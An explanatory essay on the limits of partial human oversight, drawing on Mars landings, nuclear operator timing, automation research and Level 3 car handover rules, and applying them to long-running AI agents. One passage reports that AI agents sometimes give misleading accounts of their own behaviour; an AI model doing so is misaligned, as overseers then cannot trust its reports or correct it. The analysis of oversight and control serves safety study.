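# When Partial Human Oversight Stops Being Possible: Self-Driving Cars, Weapons Out of Contact and Long-Running AI Agents

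## What partial oversight is and what would make it impossible

Under partial oversight, a machine does a task while a person can still notice, stop or correct it before it causes harm. Examples are a driver who watches a car steer itself and an engineer who reads each command before an AI agent (an AI model that carries out a task through many actions of its own) runs it. Organisations usually treat partial oversight as temporary. People supervise a new system closely, gather evidence that it works, and then gradually reduce their supervision. One participant in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), speaking of the energy industry, expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

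That plan assumes that partial oversight is possible, and for some uses it may not be. If a person cannot intervene usefully once the system runs at its intended speed or scale, or out of contact, the system must go from supervised to unsupervised operation in one step. Whoever approves that step has no record from a half-supervised stage to rely on. Whether any real deployment is like this depends on what the person is supposed to do and how long it takes.

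### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms describe a person's position relative to a "loop" of machine decisions. A person in the loop must approve each action. A person on the loop lets the machine act without approval but watches it and can stop it. A person out of the loop can neither approve actions nor stop the machine while it runs.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal roles. The process produces no output until the person in the loop approves, whereas it runs by default unless the person on the loop uses a veto to divert it. The paper notes that a well-known scale of automation treats this difference as one more increment between neighbouring levels: at one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it gives the human a limited time to object. The step is larger than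 it looks, because if the person is slow, distracted or unreachable, the machine does nothing at the first level but goes ahead at the second.

Requiring a person's approval achieves little if the person approves everything. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) does not count routine approval as oversight. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites accounts of AI-assisted targeting in which officers approved the system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds, mainly checking a demographic characteristic, without understanding how the system had classified anyone. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) objects to the loop metaphor itself because it implies safety while obscuring what the human achieves. The objection is fair. The three terms are still useful for describing who holds which power, but they don't show whether the person can use it.

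### The time condition

To correct a machine, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and act. The split follows, in plainer words, the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) listed as candidates for automation, which run from acquiring information to carrying out an action. Each step takes time, and so does any signal that has to travel between machine and person. Call the time between a usable warning and the moment when correction comes too late the time budget. Intervention can work only if

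*time budget > noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + signal delay*

Nuclear regulators apply the same test to power station operators. Under guidance on fires from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), analysts add up the time a crew needs to detect a problem, diagnose it, choose a response and carry it out, including walking to the equipment and putting on protective gear. If the total exceeds the time available, they set the probability of human error to 1.0 or leave the action out of the safety analysis.

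How much time an operator is counted as having depends on when the count starts and ends. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, counts from when the control room receives an indication of the problem to the last moment when a safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe state. That moment comes well before the plant is safe. The association of Western European nuclear regulators counts from the initiating event instead, so a slow alarm uses up part of the operator's time.

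Designers can shorten the total time by automating some of the steps. An alarm can detect a problem, and a diagnostic display can partly explain it. But a person whose only information about the situation comes from the machine is no longer an independent check on the machine. Baum and Laux stress that this dependence can arise whether the person holds a gate or a switch.

The condition failed by a wide margin when NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars on 18 February 2021. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built the rover, gave about seven minutes for the descent from the top of the atmosphere to the ground, and 11 minutes 22 seconds for a signal to reach Earth. Suppose something goes wrong at the first instant of entry, so that the budget is the full seven minutes, and the controllers need no time to notice, understand, decide or act. The warning still takes 11 minutes 22 seconds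 to reach Earth and the command takes as long to go back, for a total of 22 minutes 44 seconds. The correction reaches Mars almost 16 minutes after the rover has landed or crashed.

JPL's *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent and Landing Profile* (2021) explained before the landing that the rover would already be on the ground when the team heard that it had entered the atmosphere. Al Chen of NASA compared the task to driving a remote-control car with a 20-minute round-trip delay. JPL had arranged for an orbiter to relay detailed engineering data throughout the descent, which added only about 16 seconds to the data's travel time. The controllers could therefore follow the landing closely, but they could do nothing about it, so a live display alone should not count as oversight.

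A falling spacecraft cannot wait for instructions, but many machines can pause to give a person more time to respond. If an AI agent halts until someone approves its next command, that person can take as long as the work allows, though the work is delayed. A car is between these cases because it can stop, but stopping in a fast lane is dangerous.

### Too little time, no link, too much to review

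On Mars, the radio link worked, but there was too little time to use it. Time can also be too short when the person is nearby. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for even the person inside to correct it in the moment.

The problem is different when an enemy jams a drone's link. The operator may have minutes to spare and know exactly what to do, but cannot send the drone a command. Training the operator to react faster would not help. A link that resists jamming would help, and a good fallback might too. A fallback is what a system does when it cannot continue and nobody takes over, such as flying home or landing.

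Oversight can also fail with a perfect link and no emergency, when the person has more to check, or harder things to check, than anyone can manage. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who face an agent's reasoning, choice of tools, plans and exchanges with other software, all produced faster than they can meaningfully review. If an agent produces in one hour what takes a person three hours to check, and both work for eight hours, the person ends the day with sixteen hours of checking left. The reviewer can fall behind, skim, or slow the agent down.

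Hiring more reviewers would solve the problem of volume, at some expense, but the material would still be hard to judge. Mitchell and colleagues report that a simple-sounding question, such as why an agent changed its plan, can be practically impossible to answer, and that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. They add that long use of automation erodes the skills an overseer needs, so the same material may become harder to judge over time.

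### Impossible, unreliable or too costly

People who say that nobody could oversee a given system may mean that intervention is physically impossible, as it was over Mars. They may instead mean that a person could intervene but would often fail, or that a person could do the job properly, but only with sacrifices the system's operator won't make. Much of the dispute about forced jumps comes from shifting between these meanings.

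Nuclear safety has an established distinction between impossible and unreliable actions. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2006 draft guide from the NRC, defines an action as feasible if a crew can complete it within the available time. One success in three attempts is enough to show this. A reliable action must succeed repeatedly and at a high rate, with different crews and under somewhat varying conditions. Meeting the time condition therefore shows only that oversight is feasible.

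British practice leaves a wide margin before the physical limit. For faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes, ONR expects safety systems to start automatically, with no human action necessary. Operators may start a safety system early, but the design should prevent them from cancelling one that is responding correctly. The 30-minute figure is a design principle based on the premise that people are most likely to err just after an event begins, when many alarms sound at once and they do not yet understand what is happening. Operators can clearly do a lot in 20 minutes, and ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from any systematic analysis of how long they need.

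ONR also allows exceptions. In its example, a safety case might credit a crane driver with reacting in much less than half an hour, because the driver is already at the controls, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right response is always to stop the crane. The time a person needs evidently depends on what they were doing beforehand and how many responses they have to choose from, so a single number of seconds or minutes will not carry over from one machine to another.

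*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) observes that even where effective oversight of an agent remains possible, it can be expensive enough to undermine the reason for using one, which is that it works alone. A company in that position still has a choice, even if it is an unattractive one. The 20-second approvals of targets also look more like a decision about pace than a physical limit, though a commander might answer that a slower pace would lead to more deaths.

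Each claim needs its own kind of support. A calculation like the one for Mars can show that oversight is physically impossible. A claim that oversight is unreliable needs a measured catch rate (the share of dangerous machine errors that the overseer stops in time) and some view of how high a rate is enough. A claim that oversight would sacrifice too much needs figures for what would be lost by operating more slowly or on a smaller scale. A middle stage of partial oversight can exist even if it is unreliable. Whether it can leave more residual risk (the rate of dangerous errors that remain after the overseer has caught some) than full supervision or none is a separate question.

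The oversight threshold is the point at which a person can no longer intervene usefully during operation, whatever their formal role. It is not directly related to the "capability thresholds" in AI developers' safety policies, which are levels of ability, such as skill at finding software flaws. Developers apply stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has reached one of those levels. A mediocre agent that produces more than anyone can read has crossed the oversight threshold, though perhaps no capability threshold. An expert may still be able to oversee a very able model that has crossed a capability threshold if it writes only one short answer a day for the expert to check.

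### Control before and after operation

People who lose live control of a machine can still keep other kinds of control. Baum and Laux distinguish live correction from periodic review, which changes how the system behaves in future, and from limits that people set in advance and revise with experience. The driver who cannot correct emergency braking in the moment may still be able to adjust how readily the car brakes. In the same imagined car, lane changes wait for the driver's confirmation, and the car chooses the route unless the driver overrides it. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for the route and out of the loop for emergency braking. A forced jump may therefore affect a single function and leave the rest of the machine under supervision.

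The Mars mission relied heavily on control in advance. Engineers chose the landing site and planned four course corrections, two of them in the last 45 days of the flight. NASASpaceflight's *NASA, Perseverance in epicly successful entry, descent, and landing at Jezero Crater* (2021) reported that every landing command had to be stored on board beforehand. Within those limits, the craft worked out its own position from camera images of the ground, picked the safest spot it could reach, and could move its touchdown point by up to 600 metres. After the landing, people took charge again and ran a long programme of checks on the rover's parts and instruments.

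Review after the event protects people less when the harm is permanent. It can reverse a wrong payment and stop a fault from recurring, but it can't help the first victim of an irreversible mistake. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that rolling a system back requires a well-defined safe state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has acted on the outside world. They also have doubts about emergency stops, because someone must specify in advance which events trigger the shutdown. Holding a batch of decisions until a person has reviewed it avoids the problem of permanence. Baum and Laux rightly class this as live oversight with a delay, since the person can still act before anything takes effect.

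Researchers disagree about how far control in advance can replace live control. Baum and Laux think it may remain workable for AI agents whose speed, opacity and scale make both live correction and later review ineffective. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing before release cannot replace supervision while an agent runs, because nobody can list in advance all the sequences of actions open to a flexible agent. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because testing has to anticipate how an agent might go wrong, whereas a limit on access does not. An agent without credentials for the payment system cannot use that system, whatever leads it to try. However, access limits do not prevent mistakes inside the permitted area, and a useful agent needs a fairly large one.

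In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) describe "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons, as a relation in which people remain accountable even without constant operational control. European law puts more emphasis on oversight while a system is running. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as Gardhouse and colleagues quote it, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use", and calls for a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The duties for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027 for some types and August 2028 for others.

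## The argument that a half-supervised system can be worse than either extreme

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that people who oversee a machine often do not stay good at overseeing it, and that the problem gets worse as the machine gets better. The paper deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Laws that require people to oversee a machine while it runs assume that they will stay good at it.

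### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers often automate a process because they regard the operator as slow and unreliable. They then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that after a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may handle the plant like a novice, just when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling.

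The operator also loses track of what the plant is doing. People who control a plant by hand keep a mental picture of its current state, made up of their own recent predictions and decisions. Bainbridge noted that they may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to build up this picture before taking over. An operator who must suddenly take over from a machine has no time to do this and acts on very little information.

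Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can replace continuous monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers could make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Even an attentive person cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules if it decides faster than they do and weighs more factors. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, yet the designers may have brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough. Bainbridge called the monitor's job in that case "an impossible task".

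The most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training, because their operators get so little practice. Bainbridge also reported a concern that operators of the time were relying on skills they had learned under manual control, which later generations would not have.

### What the experiments found

*Ironies of Automation* draws on other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. Researchers have since tested its central claim by varying how much of a task the machine does, from displaying information to choosing and carrying out an action, and then making the machine fail. With a higher degree of automation (DOA), people should perform better while the machine works and worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), compare this expected pattern to felling trees,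 where the tallest fall hardest.

Three of them and another colleague had tested this in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. More automation went with better routine performance (an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments) but worse performance after the automation failed completely (−0.34 across nine). Awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29), though only five of the 11 experiments that measured it showed a loss and two showed a gain.

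In one of the 18, an expert system helped people with a navigation task. When the system failed, people with poorer awareness took longer to decide what to do, and how much control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Across the pooled experiments, the trade-off was sharpest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. Six experiments covered that change, and among them the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although only two of the six appear to have measured that performance.

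These results support Bainbridge's point that taking over is difficult, but they do not show that half-automation is the worst arrangement. Performance after a breakdown tended to decline as automation increased, and it was not especially bad at intermediate levels. All the measures also involve people working with a machine, so they cannot show how the machine would have performed alone.

Some researchers have even proposed partial automation as a remedy. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and so reduce the trouble they have when out of the loop. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets but left the pilot to release the weapon. Participants responded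 faster to a monitoring task under that arrangement than under full automation.

### Whether trained crews show the same decline

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 pooled experiments. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested for the same trade-off among licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how crews dealt with a failure, and their awareness of the situation improved.

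Other nuclear simulator experiments had produced similar results. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed several of them in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. Screening identified 17 observations in which operators had probably fallen out of the loop and 127 in which they had not. After specialists examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that performance had not declined as expected. In a 2002 experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on performance after a failure, though the participants were mostly engineers who worked alone.

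Wickens and colleagues replied that the 2020 study had not properly tested the idea. A valve in the plant failed, they said, while the computer support kept working. The awareness questionnaire covered which readings mattered, but a crew in trouble needs to know what the readings are. The study had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a real difference, and did not measure routine performance. Operators also reported more out-of-the-loop trouble with more automation, as the lumberjack comparison predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

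The objection about the valve matters most for judging oversight. The support system made no errors for the crews to catch, so the study could not measure how often they would catch one. The experiment counts against the broader claim that people with automated help lose track of what the plant is doing, but the evidence for that claim is mixed even within the nuclear industry. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures for nuclear emergencies, and found that high automation improved performance and reduced workload but lowered awareness.

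Jamieson and Skraaning distrust laboratory results because, they argue, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from simple tasks. If they are right, their own results should not generalize far either, since a reactor crew that trains together on a simulator has little in common with a driver on a motorway.

### A simple model of residual risk

Suppose a machine makes dangerous errors at a rate *f* per task, and the overseer catches a share *c* of them in time. Then

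*residual risk = f × (1 − c)*

The table applies this to three versions of a machine, with invented numbers.

| Version | Dangerous errors (*f*) | Catch rate (*c*) | Caught per 10,000 tasks | Missed per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, closely watched | 1 in 100 | 95% | 95 | 5 |
| Improved, poorly watched | 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| Mature, with nobody watching | 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 0 | 1 |

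The improved version makes a tenth as many dangerous errors as the early one, but the overseer now misses 70% of them instead of 5%, so the number that get through rises from 5 to 7. A company that judged its progress by counting interventions would see them fall from 95 to 3 and mistake this for a thirtyfold improvement, even though more errors were doing harm.

In general, let *f*₁ and *c*₁ describe the old machine and *f*₂ and *c*₂ the better one. The better machine raises total risk if

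*(1 − c₂) / (1 − c₁) > f₁ / f₂*

The improved version is less safe only if the share of errors that the overseer misses grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In the example, that share grows 14-fold while the error rate shrinks tenfold. If the overseer still caught half of the improved version's errors, the two versions would be equally safe.

The left side of the condition cannot exceed 1/(1 − *c*₁), because an overseer can't miss more than all of the errors. With an early catch rate of 95%, that limit is 20, so a machine with less than a twentieth of the early version's errors is safer however badly people watch it. With an early catch rate of 50%, the limit is only 2. A dangerous middle therefore requires an overseer who starts out very good and gets much worse while the machine improves only moderately.

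The pooled experiments do not establish a decline that steep. Rank correlations show the direction of an effect but not its size, and the experiments varied how much of the task the machine did rather than how often it failed, as the model does. Bainbridge did expect people to stop monitoring effectively once a machine had worked acceptably for a long time. The catch rate could also fall while people stay just as attentive, if engineers fix the obvious errors first and leave the ones that are hard to spot.

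### Whether removing the person would help

Removing the overseer would make the improved version in the table more dangerous, with 10 errors per 10,000 tasks getting through instead of 7. In this model, removing the person never lowers the risk for any given *f*, because a catch rate cannot be less than zero. The mature version is safer because it makes fewer errors, and an overseer who caught only one in ten of them would make it slightly safer still. A dangerous middle is therefore a reason to delay releasing the improved version and to keep the early one under close watch until the mature one is ready.

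In this model, however, an overseer only removes errors. A real overseer can also add them by overriding a machine that was right. If this happens at a rate *a*, the residual risk becomes *f* × (1 − *c*) + *a*, and removing the person lowers it whenever *a* is greater than *f* × *c*. For the improved version, *f* × *c* is 3 in 10,000. For the mature version, an overseer with the same 30% catch rate would prevent only 3 errors in 100,000 tasks, so one harmful override in every 30,000 tasks would outweigh the benefit. As the machine improves, it takes fewer harmful overrides to cancel out the overseer's benefit. This supports the British nuclear practice of preventing operators from cancelling a safety system that is responding correctly.

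Handovers can create hazards too. A machine that relies on a person to take over in difficult moments can fail during the transfer, a risk that a machine with a good fallback of its own would avoid. People need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, so *f* may be higher if the designers counted on them to switch quickly.

Supervision can also prevent a better design. Bainbridge pointed out that if a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods the person understands, at a speed the person can match, even if other methods are technically more efficient. If those other methods are also safer, a company that insists on close supervision gives up some safety.

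In all three cases, having a person present changes more than the share of errors caught, so the fair comparison is between the best machine designed to run alone and the best supervised one. Showing that the combination performs badly is not enough. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath that supports removing the computer rather than the person. Computer help made overall performance worse in that study because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added to the work.

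### Why companies might stop supervising anyway

Even where supervision makes a system safer, companies may not keep paying for it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that today's "human-in-the-loop" arrangement is "dynamically unstable". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but checking the result takes human time, so its cost cannot fall nearly as fast. As a result, a growing number of tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

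Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of capable overseers to shrink. Companies give entry-level work to AI, so fewer juniors gain the experience that would make them experts. Existing experts turn what they know into training data for the systems that will replace them. Bainbridge reported much the same concern about later generations of operators, though Catalini and colleagues are writing about expert work across the whole economy.

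They also argue that it becomes "privately rational" for a company to deploy systems that nobody has checked. The residual-risk model can illustrate this with a few more invented numbers. If each dangerous error costs the company $10,000, the overseer's work is worth *f* × *c* × $10,000 per task, which is $95 for the early version and $3 for the improved one. If checking a task costs $5, the company saves money by dropping the overseer once the improved version arrives, and the errors that get through rise from 7 to 10 per 10,000 tasks. Suppose the same error costs society as a whole $100,000. The overseer's work on the improved version was then worth $30 a task to society, six times what it cost. Partial oversight was still possible and reduced harm, but the company dropped it because it bore only a tenth of the damage.

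The argument depends heavily on the assumption that checking will stay expensive. Catalini and colleagues do not think the outcome is inevitable, and they recommend tools that make AI systems easier to inspect, simulated practice to build expertise, and liability rules that make companies pay for the risks they create. They distrust using AI to check AI, because systems with similar blind spots would miss the same errors.

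Better design can also raise catch rates. In the invented example, an overseer who caught 80% of the improved version's errors would let through 2 per 10,000 tasks, fewer than with the early version. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is unrealistic, practise on a simulator. Automatic controls should also fail obviously, since a controller that compensates for a fault can hide the fault until it is beyond control. For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate pauses, displays that help people keep track, rotation of overseers and training. Bainbridge thought the popular idea of staging extra computer failures to keep people alert was a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the system.

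These remedies work best when a failure develops over minutes. If there is less time, operators may be able to gain some with a response they have practised until it needs no thought. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response would do, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, in her view they should not build the process.

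## Level 3 cars: how the handover works and how fast drivers respond

A Level 3 car lets the driver look away from the road but relies on them to take over when needed, and on a motorway they may have only seconds to act. This can work only if the car alerts the driver early enough, the driver responds well enough, and the car has a sensible fallback if the driver doesn't take over.

### What changes between Levels 2, 3 and 4

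SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes the usual definitions in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. The standard classifies driving features by what the person and the machine each do.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Car | Driver | Driver |
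| 3 | Car | Car | "Fallback-ready user" |
| 4 | Car | Car | Car |

Features at all three levels work only within set operating conditions, such as motorways in fair weather.

At Level 2 the driver is on the loop, watching constantly and correcting the car when necessary. At Level 3 the driver becomes a fallback-ready user, who must be able to drive and be "receptive" to the car's requests to take over and to obvious mechanical failures. SAE International distinguishes being receptive from monitoring, since a person can hear a fire alarm without having watched it. A fallback-ready user should notice a burst tyre dragging the car sideways, even if the car makes no request, but is not expected to notice that the glass has dropped out of a side mirror.

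At Level 4 the person is a passenger and may sleep. If the motorway ends and the passenger doesn't wake up, the car brings itself to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which the standard calls a minimal risk condition.

A Level 3 driver can override the car at any time, as a person on the loop can, but has no duty to watch the road and so may not know when to override it. Except in the case of obvious mechanical failures, the driver's oversight begins when the car asks for it. SAE International says the car must then be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds". Manufacturers assign the level themselves, based on how they intend the feature to work, and no set of tests can determine it. A person who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car is still, by definition, its fallback-ready user, meaning the person expected to take over when the car asks.

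### A handover, step by step

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which many countries use to approve Level 3 cars, sets more precise rules. The version that took effect in January 2023 covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. These systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

The car must continually check that a driver is available to take over. It must request a handover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it has not, it gives a distinctive warning, which can last at most 15 seconds before the car must request a handover.

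The handover request combines a visual signal with a sound or a physical warning such as a vibration. The car switches off any film or game on its own screens. Within four seconds it must escalate the request and, if it is moving, include a physical warning. Meanwhile it keeps driving, and it may slow down but should not normally stop.

A driver can respond by taking hold of the steering wheel, provided the car confirms that the driver is attentive. Looking at the mirrors or mainly at the road ahead is enough to count as attentive. The driver can also take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel.

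If the driver does nothing, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" at least ten seconds after the request. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop in the safest place it can reach, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. After a severe failure of the car or its driving system, the manoeuvre may start immediately.

A driver who nods off just after the last sign of availability could go 30 seconds before the car gives its warning, 15 more before the request and another 10 before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would cover about 2 km in those 55 seconds with nobody able to take over. A camera that detects closed eyes could shorten that time considerably.

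*Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) describes the United Nations regulation as requiring at least ten seconds for the transition of control. This minimum limits how soon the car may stop waiting for an unresponsive driver to take over, but it does not ensure that the danger is at least ten seconds away. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to be able to stop before reaching it. For an unplanned event, it must make the request when it detects the problem, however close that is.

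In ten seconds a car travels about 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² then takes another 35 metres at the lower speed and 163 metres at the higher one. A car that holds its speed for ten seconds while it waits for the driver, then brakes, needs about 200 metres of clear road at 60 km/h and more than 520 metres at 130 km/h.

### How fast drivers respond

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 mean or median takeover times, which averaged 2.72 seconds. These times were measured from the takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver intervened. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and five used a real car.

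Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. The longest mean came from an experiment in which the takeover request started a 60-second countdown. Those drivers could probably have acted sooner. Zhang and colleagues point out that drivers with more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position, so a long takeover time can reflect low urgency rather than inability to respond faster.

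Comparisons within experiments show what else lengthens the response.

| Condition | Average increase in takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Visual request only, instead of an audible one | 1.41 s | Five or fewer |
| Longer time budget, instead of a shorter one | 1.35 s | Six or more |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s | Six or more |
| Eyes closed, instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 s | Five or fewer |
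| First takeover, instead of the second | 1.00 s | Six or more |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Hands-free visual task, instead of no task | 0.29 s | Six or more |

The result for handheld devices shows a gap in the regulation, because a car that blanks its own screen doesn't stop the driver from using a phone. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning drivers from handheld tasks wherever urgent takeovers are possible. They found no clear effect of age, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

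The average is probably too optimistic, because drivers respond faster with practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants went through several conditions, so many of them had recently practised. An owner may go weeks without a request to take over, and requests will become rarer as the car improves. The skill of responding within seconds can then fade from lack of use, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

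Average response times also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most. Suppose 99 drivers respond in 2.5 seconds and one takes 25 seconds. The mean is 2.7 seconds, close to the meta-analysis figure, yet one driver in 100 is still not driving when the ten seconds run out. Real takeover times do have a long tail of slow responses. Studies also tended to leave out participants who never responded, which made the reported means look better. Zhang and colleagues say that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver, and warn against using their results to set a safe time budget.

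Such cases are foreseeable. Hua and colleagues cite studies of Level 3 misuse that recorded people sleeping, leaving the driver's seat and driving under the influence. Even a conscientious driver may not be ready, because an absorbing activity slows the response and having nothing to do causes drowsiness. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026), a study of smells and sounds as takeover reminders, used 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving because long periods of low engagement can make drivers sleepier and less ready.

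### From touching the controls to driving well

Takeover time usually ends at the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers often define as turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* describes the full sequence, in which drivers notice and interpret the request, reorient to the road, choose an action, intervene and stabilise the car. Takeover time covers every step except stabilising the car, but it does not show whether the driver did the earlier steps properly, because a startled driver can make either input without knowing what is on the road.

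In a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025, preprint) call it "rush control" when drivers have to act before they understand the situation. Some of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled found this pattern. Short time budgets and heavy mental workload made drivers respond quickly but hazardously, with severe braking or steering.

How long full recovery takes is less certain. The published version of the review (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*) estimates it indirectly, using ten experiments that recommended a time budget and subtracting the takeover time in each. Drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to make their first input, and the recommended budgets allowed another 6 seconds. By that measure, drivers first touch the controls less than a third of the way through the time that a good takeover needs.

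The estimate is rough because each experiment tested only a few time budgets. One that compared four seconds with eight, for example, could not show whether six was better. The criteria also differed, with some experiments using safety and others partly using efficiency or comfort. The review describes stronger evidence from a study by Li, Wang and colleagues, which compared different amounts of time remaining after the driver's first input. Four seconds was the shortest time that met the researchers' limit on collisions.

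Experiments have often given drivers seven seconds to take over, but Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers with seven seconds had low awareness of the situation. Ten seconds would satisfy nine of the ten recommendations that Liang and colleagues used. The exception comes from Wu and colleagues, who tested budgets from 3 to 15 seconds at only 60 km/h in a 2024 experiment and recommended 15. Their drivers' average first response never exceeded 3.5 seconds, so a designer who looked only at takeover time would have thought seven seconds ample. Hua and colleagues found no generally accepted threshold. They conclude that ten seconds is often enough after an undemanding activity, but that sudden obstacles or deeply distracting tasks may require more.

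A longer budget can also do harm, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore expect outcomes to improve and then worsen as the budget grows, though they have not established which length is best. They favour budgets that adapt to the driver. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) proposes setting the budget at the predicted takeover time plus a limited buffer.

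This could help with a motorway exit, since the car can send a distracted driver the takeover request sooner. It helps much less with a hazard that the car has only just detected, because the distance to it is fixed, so the car can gain time only by slowing down. The drivers who respond most slowly are probably also the hardest to predict.

### Recognising the limit in time

Every handover depends on the car detecting in advance that it will need one. This is fairly easy for planned events, such as the end of a motorway, because they can be marked on a map. The United Nations text also lists unplanned events, including roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, approaching emergency vehicles and a load falling from a lorry. Bad weather may build up over minutes, but a falling load leaves almost no time for a handover.

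Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h can reliably recognise an obstacle 200 metres away. At that speed it would reach the obstacle in 5.5 seconds, but it must normally give the driver ten seconds to take over. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs 163 metres to stop, so it can wait only about one second before it brakes. To give the driver ten seconds and still be able to stop, it would have to recognise the obstacle from more than 520 metres away.

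The regulation makes the car responsible for such obstacles. The car must be able to stop for a blocked lane at any speed it operates at, and the manufacturer must base the declared top speed on the sensors' range. If a vehicle travelling 36 km/h slower cuts in, and its movement has been visible for long enough, the car must avoid a collision that is only about 1.2 seconds away. Few drivers could look up from a film and brake in that time. For sudden hazards, then, a Level 3 car has already passed the oversight threshold, and the driver deals with slower problems.

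Some of those slower problems have no clear starting point. In an example from SAE International, a car that needs visible lane markings keeps driving through a short faded stretch by following the vehicle ahead and using its map. When the markings disappear for longer, it alerts the driver to take over. If it does this at every faded line, drivers will learn to ignore the alerts, but if it delays the alert until a takeover is clearly necessary, the driver has less time to respond.

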